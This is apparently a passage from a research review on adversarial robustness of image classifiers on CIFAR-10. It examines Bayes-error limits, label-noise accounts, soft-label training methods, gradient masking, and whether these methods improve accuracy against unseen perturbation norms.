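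Zhang and Sun model the robustness requirement as a blur that spreads each example's label over its neighbourhood, so the class distributions overlap more. They prove that this blurring never lowers the Bayes error. On Moons, a two-dimensional toy problem where the class distributions are known, a perturbation budget of 0.15 raised the Bayes error from 8.54% to 9.24%. They calculated that no classifier could exceed 85.72% robust accuracy there. A trained network reached 84.24%, so the limit seems to be a good guide to achievable robust accuracy when the true distribution is known.

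Nobody has such a formula for photographs, so Zhang and Sun estimated the distributions for CIFAR-10 with kernel density estimation, which places a smooth bump around each training image and adds the bumps up. This gave a limit of 67.49% at a budget of 2/255.

Measured accuracies exceed this limit. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports 76.14% accuracy under AutoAttack at 2/255. Bartoldson and colleagues' network reaches 73.71% at 8/255, and an image that withstands every change of up to 8/255 also withstands every change of up to 2/255. These results don't strictly refute the limit, because accuracy under attack can overstate true robustness. But the limit is meant to hold for every classifier, and it could hold for Bartoldson and colleagues' network only if AutoAttack, searching within 8/255, missed adversarial examples within 2/255 for more than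 6% of the test images.

The density estimate is the most likely source of the error. With 5,000 training images per class in 3,072 dimensions, the estimated overlap between classes depends heavily on the width of the bumps. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* measured wide gaps between classes, which suggest little overlap. Zhang and Sun reply that taking and compressing a photograph loses information, so some uncertainty is inevitable. They point to CIFAR-10H, in which people relabelled clean CIFAR-10 images and disagreed on more than a third of them.

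That is good evidence that clean labels are uncertain, but a stricter version of their limit overstates the effect of this uncertainty. It counts any image with an uncertain label against robust accuracy, even if the image is 99% likely to be a cat. Under that rule, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 would have to stay below two-thirds even without perturbations.

### Artificial data with known labels

In artificial problems the true label of every perturbed input is known. Jacobsen and colleagues used two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3. A point's class is the sphere it lies on. Their classifier measures a point's distance from the centre but ignores ten of the 500 coordinates. It is nearly perfect on ordinary test points because those ten coordinates usually contribute only about 2% of the squared distance.

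An attacker can move a typical inner point to the outer sphere by changing only those ten coordinates, with a total $\ell_2$ change of about 0.7. This changes the true class but cannot change the classifier's output. Ordinary adversarial examples don't exist for the inner sphere, and invariance-based ones don't exist for the outer sphere, so a test for only one kind would miss the adversarial examples on one of the spheres.

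Tramèr and colleagues constructed a problem in which the dataset's labels don't reveal a classifier's errors on perturbed inputs. The true class is the sign of one feature, which is always 0.5 or −0.5. A second feature, always 1 or −1, agrees with the class about 95% of the time in the training data but is almost uninformative outside it. A classifier that uses only the second feature withstands $\ell_\infty$ changes of up to 0.99 and has about 95% robust accuracy by the dataset's labels. But a change of just over 0.5 to the first feature reverses the true class. If an attacker makes that change to every input the classifier originally got right, the classifier is wrong on all inputs.

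Examples like these prove that high measured robustness can coexist with wrong answers. We can't infer from them how common this is in photographs, because their designers chose how far apart the classes are and which features predict them.

### Model probabilities and human probabilities

A network's own probabilities are the easiest substitute for human votes to obtain, and Dong and colleagues used them for their corrected labels. This substitution assumes that a robust network's predictions are less confident on the same images that people are unsure about.

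Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, give reasons to doubt it. They took four robust ImageNet classifiers, all trained against $\ell_\infty$ perturbations of 4/255, and used an image generator to produce 1,008 pictures on which two of the classifiers confidently disagreed. For example, one might label a picture a lion and the other a golden retriever. Sixty people chose between the two classes, with ten judgements per picture and three levels of confidence.

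On pictures designed to make it disagree with another classifier, each of the four robust classifiers matched individual people's choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time. The majority choice of the other participants matched them about 86% of the time. The classifiers' average is near 50% partly by design, because whenever one classifier in a pair agrees with a person, the other disagrees. The more informative result is that none of the four did clearly better than the rest. Another 17 robust classifiers, which were not used to make the pictures, matched people 67.3% of the time, while people matched one another 81.3% of the time. So even when people mostly agree on a picture, a robust network may not predict their answer well.

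These pictures were designed to target disagreements between networks and aren't photographs perturbed within a norm budget, so the results don't measure how much the true label distribution changes in adversarial training. But Reznik and colleagues collected several independent judgements of each image, which is the kind of data the label-noise theory needs.

Ten judgements are too few to measure a small shift in one image. If the true probability of "cat" is 0.9, all ten people will still say "cat" about 35% of the time. But with ten judgements each of 1,000 clean photographs and their perturbed versions, random variation in the votes would affect the average shift by less than one percentage point, so a mismatch of 0.1 would be easy to detect.

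## Does correcting the labels help against unseen attacks?

If poorly fitting labels cause the weakness against new attacks, better labels should reduce it, even when the training attack stays the same. Many researchers have softened or refined the labels in adversarial training, but most tested the network only on the kind of attack it had trained on. The few results on other attacks come from methods that changed more than the labels.

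### What each account predicts

Dong and colleagues' label-noise account predicts that correcting the labels will improve robustness to the training attack, mostly late in training, when a network with copied labels overfits. It makes no direct prediction about other attacks. But if wrong labels damage what the network learns in general, some of the gain should carry over, and labels close to $p(y|x')$ should help more than equally soft but less accurate ones. If the damage instead comes from memorising hard images, the labels' accuracy shouldn't matter, and any label that is uncertain on those images should help.

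Stutz and colleagues argue that a model's confidence has to fall as an image moves away from the clean one. Training with a label that is equally soft everywhere in the norm ball doesn't produce this drop. The benefit of the drop should appear mainly when the model can reject inputs.

The remaining accounts give less reason to expect a gain. A label of 90% cat and 10% dog still trains the network to rely less on the dog-like features that an $\ell_\infty$ attack adds, but it does not reduce reliance on features that only an $\ell_1$ attack can reverse. If two attacks conflict, no label removes the conflict. If each attack is a new data distribution, new labels leave the network with much the same inputs. Dai and colleagues bound the loss under unseen attacks using variation, the distance that an attack can move the network's outputs. Softer labels might reduce variation, but halving all of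 a network's raw outputs would also halve it without changing any decision.

A network that gets better on clean images and on its training attack usually gets better on other attacks too. A gain on an unseen attack is therefore evidence of better transfer only if it is larger than the gain expected from those improvements.

### Softer labels under the training attack

Label smoothing is the simplest change. It takes a share $r$ of the probability from the copied class and spreads it evenly over all $K$ classes. With $r = 0.2$ and ten classes, the label for a cat becomes 0.82 for "cat" and 0.02 for everything else. Yu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Soften to Defend*, object that an even split treats trucks and dogs as equally likely alternatives to a cat. Their self-guided label refinement uses the network's own predictions $f$ instead:

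$$y_t = r\,\tilde p_t + (1-r)\,y, \qquad \tilde p_t = \alpha\,\tilde p_{t-1} + (1-\alpha)\big[\lambda f(x) + (1-\lambda) f(x')\big]$$

Here $y$ is the copied label and $\tilde p_t$ is a running average of the predictions for the clean and attacked versions of the image. If the copied label is cat and the average is 0.6 cat and 0.3 dog, then $r = 0.2$ gives a target of 0.92 cat and 0.06 dog. Raising $r$ from 0.2 to 0.8 softened the labels too much, lowering clean accuracy from 83.5% to 69.1% and robust accuracy from 54.9% to 48.3%.

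Wu, Wang and Chen (2023), in *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training*, mix the original label with soft labels from a teacher whose weights are a running average of the network's own. They reduce the teacher's share of the mix when it is wrong. Suppose the share is usually 0.8, and the teacher gives a cat picture 0.5 for "dog" and 0.3 for "cat". The share falls by the difference, 0.2, to 0.6. The target is then 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.58 for "cat" and 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 for "dog", so "cat" still has the highest probability. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the method raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 48.81% to 50.38% at the best checkpoint and from 43.19% to 47.18% at the last.

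This teacher receives only the clean image, so every perturbed version within the budget gets the same soft label. *Alleviating Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training With Consistency Regularization* (2022) similarly trains the network's output on the attacked image to match a teacher's output on the clean one. Such labels may be less overconfident, but they don't account for any change the perturbation makes to the true probabilities, which is the mismatch Dong and colleagues describe.

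Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025) come closest to testing labels alone, in *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation*. They first moved 20% of the probability away from the correct class for every CIFAR-10 image. Then they moved only 5% for the classes that networks find hard and 35% for the easy ones. Average accuracy under PGD hardly changed (52.12% and 52.36%), but in the two weakest classes it rose from 24.2% to 30.2% and from 30.9% to 39.1%. So labels alone can strongly affect which images withstand an attack. This fits poorly with the idea that soft labels help by being accurate, because the hard classes did better with sharper labels even though one would expect them to be more ambiguous.

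The effect of soft labels also depends on which model produces them. Lee and Chung trained a network on the predictions of an earlier copy of itself. This reduced robust overfitting if the copy was saved when it performed best, but made it worse if the copy had already overfitted.

None of these results involves an unseen attack or a model that can reject inputs. Wu and colleagues describe AutoAttack as a test of unseen attacks, but it searches within the same $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255 they used in training.

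### How soft labels can mislead an attack

Soft labels can also raise measured accuracy by making the attack fail. PGD tries to maximize cross-entropy loss, so it may choose a perturbation that spreads the probability widely but leaves the correct class most likely, instead of one that produces a wrong answer. Networks trained on soft labels start out less confident, so an attack has more ways to raise the loss without crossing a decision boundary.

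The gradients can also become less useful to an attack. Wu and colleagues found that the loss changed less around each image with their labels than with copied ones. PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so shrinking every gradient equally doesn't weaken the attack unless the values round to zero. But when the loss is almost flat, small irregularities can determine the direction of each step. An attack that follows the gradients may then miss adversarial examples, which is called gradient masking. Small gradients alone don't prove masking, since a truly robust network has them too.

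AutoAttack includes two checks for this, a search that doesn't use gradients and a loss that doesn't change when the network's raw outputs are scaled. The loss is the gap between the outputs for the correct class and the best wrong class, divided by the gap between the largest and third-largest outputs. Outputs of 5, 3 and 1, with the first class correct, give 2/4 = 0.5, and halving all three still gives 0.5. Another check is to use perturbations made on a different network. If these transferred attacks do more damage than a direct attack, the direct attack is failing.

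Wu and colleagues also increased the number of PGD steps and the perturbation budget. Using more than 16 steps made almost no difference, and raising the budget eventually brought accuracy down to zero. We'd expect both results without masking.

The next table uses Yu and colleagues' figures for the best checkpoints of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, trained and tested with $\ell_\infty$ perturbations of 8/255. Standard adversarial training reached 50.7% accuracy under 20-step PGD and 47.7% under AutoAttack. Temporal ensembling penalises predictions that differ from the network's own past predictions, and weight perturbation trains the network to tolerate small harmful changes to its weights.

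| Change to standard training | Gain under PGD (points) | Gain under AutoAttack (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Label smoothing | 3.0 | 0.7 |
| Self-teacher labels of Dong and colleagues | 3.9 | 1.4 |
| Temporal ensembling | 5.1 | 2.9 |
| Self-guided refinement | 5.7 | 3.5 |
| Weight perturbation, labels unchanged | 4.7 | 2.9 |

Most of the gain from label smoothing disappears under AutoAttack, while over half of the gain from self-guided refinement remains. The gain from weight perturbation also shrinks, by 1.8 points, so the drop between the columns doesn't measure only masking by soft labels.

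In a more worrying case, *Consistency Regularization for Adversarial Robustness* (Tack, Yu and colleagues, 2021) added a penalty to TRADES that makes a network's predictions agree across two attacked copies of an image. When the penalty measured disagreement by KL divergence, accuracy rose from 50.83% to 53.58% under PGD but fell from 46.32% to 43.25% under AutoAttack, so a test with PGD alone would have shown an improvement. This network's average confidence on clean images was only 0.37, compared with more than 0.56 for the other networks, and Tack and colleagues suspect that the low confidence made it vulnerable.

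### Consistency regularisation on other norms

The main version of their method gives the best evidence on unseen attacks. It makes two random alterations of each image, $T_1(x)$ and $T_2(x)$, for example by cropping or recolouring it, and attacks each one separately. The network learns from both attacked copies with the copied label, plus the penalty

$$\mathrm{JS}\Big(\hat f\big(T_1(x)+\delta_1\big)\,\Big\|\,\hat f\big(T_2(x)+\delta_2\big)\Big)$$

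The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JS) is the average KL divergence from each of two distributions to their midpoint, so each prediction acts as a soft target for the other. But $\hat f$ is the network's prediction sharpened at a temperature of 0.5, which turns 0.6 and 0.4 into 0.69 and 0.31. The objective also keeps the copied label, so this is not a label correction in Dong and colleagues' sense.

The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 without rejection. All networks were trained against $\ell_\infty$ perturbations of 8/255. Every attack is 100-step PGD except those labeled AutoAttack.

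| Test | Standard (%) | With weight perturbation (%) | With consistency (%) | TRADES (%) | TRADES with consistency (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 84.57 | 80.34 | 86.45 | 82.87 | 83.63 |
| $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 44.86 | 55.39 | 56.38 | 50.83 | 54.89 |
| $\ell_\infty$, 8/255, AutoAttack | 40.43 | 49.60 | 48.57 | 46.32 | 47.68 |
| $\ell_\infty$, 16/255 | 19.23 | – | 23.47 | 24.17 | 26.52 |
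| $\ell_2$, 0.59 | 52.56 | 61.39 | 65.81 | 56.14 | 63.70 |
| $\ell_2$, 1.18 | 25.68 | 36.05 | 36.87 | 28.94 | 39.16 |
| $\ell_1$, 7.8 | 45.96 | 56.30 | 58.66 | 44.08 | 56.48 |
| $\ell_1$, 15.7 | 36.85 | 48.37 | 50.79 | 29.58 | 48.32 |

About 80% of the consistency penalty's improvement against unseen $\ell_2$ and $\ell_1$ attacks is available from weight perturbation, which neither changes the labels nor adds a consistency penalty. Averaged over the four $\ell_2$ and $\ell_1$ rows, accuracy is 40.3% with standard training, 50.5% with weight perturbation and 53.0% with consistency. Over standard training, weight perturbation gains 10.3 points on these unseen norms and 10.5 on the training attack under PGD, while consistency gains 12.8 and 11.5. This suggests that much of the improvement on unseen norms follows from higher accuracy on the training attack. Consistency's remaining 2.5-point advantage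 is hard to credit to better transfer, because the consistency network is also 6.1 points more accurate on clean images.

On Tiny-ImageNet, weight perturbation accounts for only 4.8 of the 11.6 points gained on the same four tests. But the difference in clean accuracy is also larger there, at 9.9 points, and it probably matters more because the attacks are mild. The larger $\ell_1$ attack lowered the consistency network's accuracy only from 50.15% to 42.65%.

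TRADES is the exception. Adding consistency raised its accuracy on the training attack by 4.1 points under PGD and 1.4 under AutoAttack, and on the two $\ell_2$ tests by 7.6 and 10.2 points. The larger gains on the $\ell_2$ tests are the strongest sign in these studies that transfer itself improved.

The labels may not be responsible for the improvement, though. The consistency networks were trained with AutoAugment, a varied set of image alterations, while the comparison networks had only crops and flips. For standard training, AutoAugment alone raised accuracy on the training attack from 44.86% to 55.18%, and the penalty added just 1.2 points. Tack and colleagues don't give this breakdown for the other norms.

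The results also come from the end of training, when the standard network had overfitted. At the best checkpoints, consistency raised AutoAttack accuracy by only 1.4 points, compared with 8.1 at the end of training, and with TRADES it lowered accuracy by 0.3 points. These figures don't show how an early-stopped network would have done against $\ell_2$ attacks.

The $\ell_1$ attack was probably too weak. Croce and Hein measured only 8.1% accuracy for a large $\ell_\infty$-trained network at an $\ell_1$ budget of 12, but the standard network here kept 36.85% at a larger budget of 15.7. When Tack and colleagues trained a network against $\ell_2$, doubling the $\ell_1$ budget lowered its accuracy only from 80.60% to 79.05%. Transfer was mixed for that network too. The consistency penalty raised its accuracy from 57.67% to 64.76% against $\ell_\infty$ perturbations of 4/255, but lowered it from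 41.98% to 41.25% against $\ell_2$ perturbations of 1.0, twice the training budget.

Accuracy against transferred attacks, which used perturbations made on a larger network, rose from 68.25% to 74.21%. This is good evidence that the gain on the training attack is real. But the transferred attacks and AutoAttack both stayed within the training budget, so the evidence for gains on other norms comes only from PGD.

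### Evidential adversarial training

*Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt, 2026) changes how the network represents confidence. The network outputs an amount of evidence for each class, adds 1 to each amount, and divides each result by their total to get probabilities. With ten classes, 20 units of evidence for "cat" and none for the rest give "cat" a probability of 21/30 = 0.70. If an attack cuts the evidence for "cat" to 6, its probability falls to 7/16 ≈ 0.44, and the model can reject the image as too uncertain.

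As in TRADES, the network learns the ordinary label on clean images only. A second loss term keeps the logarithms of the network's adjusted evidence similar on clean and attacked versions of an image, while the training attack is designed to make them differ. The method therefore changes the loss and the attack as well as the role of the label.

The table shows results for a WideResNet-34-10 on CIFAR-10 with basic data augmentation. IKL-AT is related to TRADES but uses a modified KL divergence and weight perturbation. AUGRC is the share of inputs that the model accepts and gets wrong, averaged over all possible rejection thresholds, so lower is better. The accuracies don't involve rejection.

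| Method | Clean (%) | AutoAttack, $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 (%) | Common corruptions (%) | AUGRC under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 85.11 | 51.63 | 76.10 | 12.32 |
| IKL-AT | 85.04 | 56.18 | 76.69 | 11.27 |
| Evidential | 88.16 | 55.38 | 79.91 | 10.70 |

The evidential network scores 3.1 points higher than IKL-AT on clean images and 3.2 points higher on corrupted ones, but 0.8 points lower under AutoAttack. Its higher clean accuracy is therefore enough to explain its better result on corruptions, which are the only unseen changes in the table.

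Sournac and colleagues also report 74.01% accuracy under $\ell_2$ attacks of size 0.5, compared with 73.86% for IKL-AT and 70.16% for standard training. This probably isn't evidence of transfer, because these networks were presumably trained against $\ell_2$ attacks. The standard network has 90.79% clean accuracy in the $\ell_2$ results but 85.11% in the $\ell_\infty$ results. Clean accuracy doesn't depend on the attack used for testing, so the two sets of results come from different networks. The main comparison across $\ell_\infty$ budgets runs from 0 to 8/255, so it includes no attacks larger than the training budget.

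One of their experiments does isolate the effect of the loss function on clean accuracy. With AugMix augmentation, and with the alignment term and weight perturbation kept in place, replacing cross-entropy with the evidential loss raised clean accuracy from 83.89% to 86.88% and AutoAttack accuracy from 55.23% to 56.15%. This is useful for ordinary accuracy, but the experiment again covers only the perturbation budget used in training.

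Testing rejection requires an attack that searches for confident mistakes, but AutoAttack searches for any mistake. With Cutout augmentation, which masks part of each training image, IKL-AT's AUGRC was worse under 100-step PGD (14.06) than under AutoAttack (12.14), even though PGD generally causes fewer misclassifications. The evidential network still did better than IKL-AT under PGD, at 13.14, but neither attack was designed to get past the rejection rule.

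### The experiment that would separate the accounts

None of these studies varied only the labels and then tested several unseen types of attack. Zhao and colleagues varied only the labels but reported results only for PGD. Tack and colleagues tested other norms but also changed the augmentation and the loss. Stutz and colleagues also tested confidence-calibrated training on other norms, but that method changed the attack as well as the labels.

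A controlled version would train the same network on the same images with at least five kinds of label for the perturbed image:

| Label | Reason to include it |
|---|---|
| Copied | Gives the baseline |
| Smoothed evenly | Shows the effect of softness alone |
| A robust teacher's prediction for the clean image | Adds similarities between classes |
| The same teacher's prediction for the perturbed image | Tries to follow $p(y\mid x')$ |
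| The teacher's prediction for a different perturbed image of the same class | Keeps the softness but removes information about this image |

The last two rows matter most. If accurate labels help, training on the teacher's prediction for the right image should work better than training on its prediction for the wrong one. If both work equally well, soft labels are enough, even if they are inaccurate. The perturbations change throughout training, so people can't label all of them, but they could label a sample to check whether the teacher's predictions are close to $p(y|x')$.

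The training attack should have the same loss, budget and number of steps for every version, and it should always aim away from the original class. Wu and colleagues use the softened label in the attack as well, so changing their labels also changes the perturbations. Even with the same attack settings, the perturbations will differ somewhat between versions because they depend on the network. Storing one fixed set of perturbations would remove this difference, but the network would then not learn to resist attacks aimed at itself. All versions should also use the same augmentation and total computation, including the computation used for the teacher.

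The tests should cover $\ell_2$ changes, sparse $\ell_1$ changes, elastic warping, recolouring and patches, each at several sizes. Each test needs an attack adapted to the finished network, a loss unaffected by scaling, a gradient-free search and perturbations transferred from the copied-label network. The main comparison should not let networks reject inputs. A separate comparison could allow rejection, with attacks designed to cause confident mistakes.

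Researchers would need to report the best and last checkpoints, and compare checkpoints with similar accuracy on clean images and on the training attack. Otherwise, a reduction in robust overfitting could again be mistaken for better transfer. Five training runs per label might be enough. Across five runs, Tack and colleagues found standard deviations of 0.28 and 0.14 points under AutoAttack for networks without and with their method. With that much variation, the difference between two five-run averages has a standard error of about 0.14 points, so a one-point effect would be easy to detect, although results on unseen attacks may vary more.
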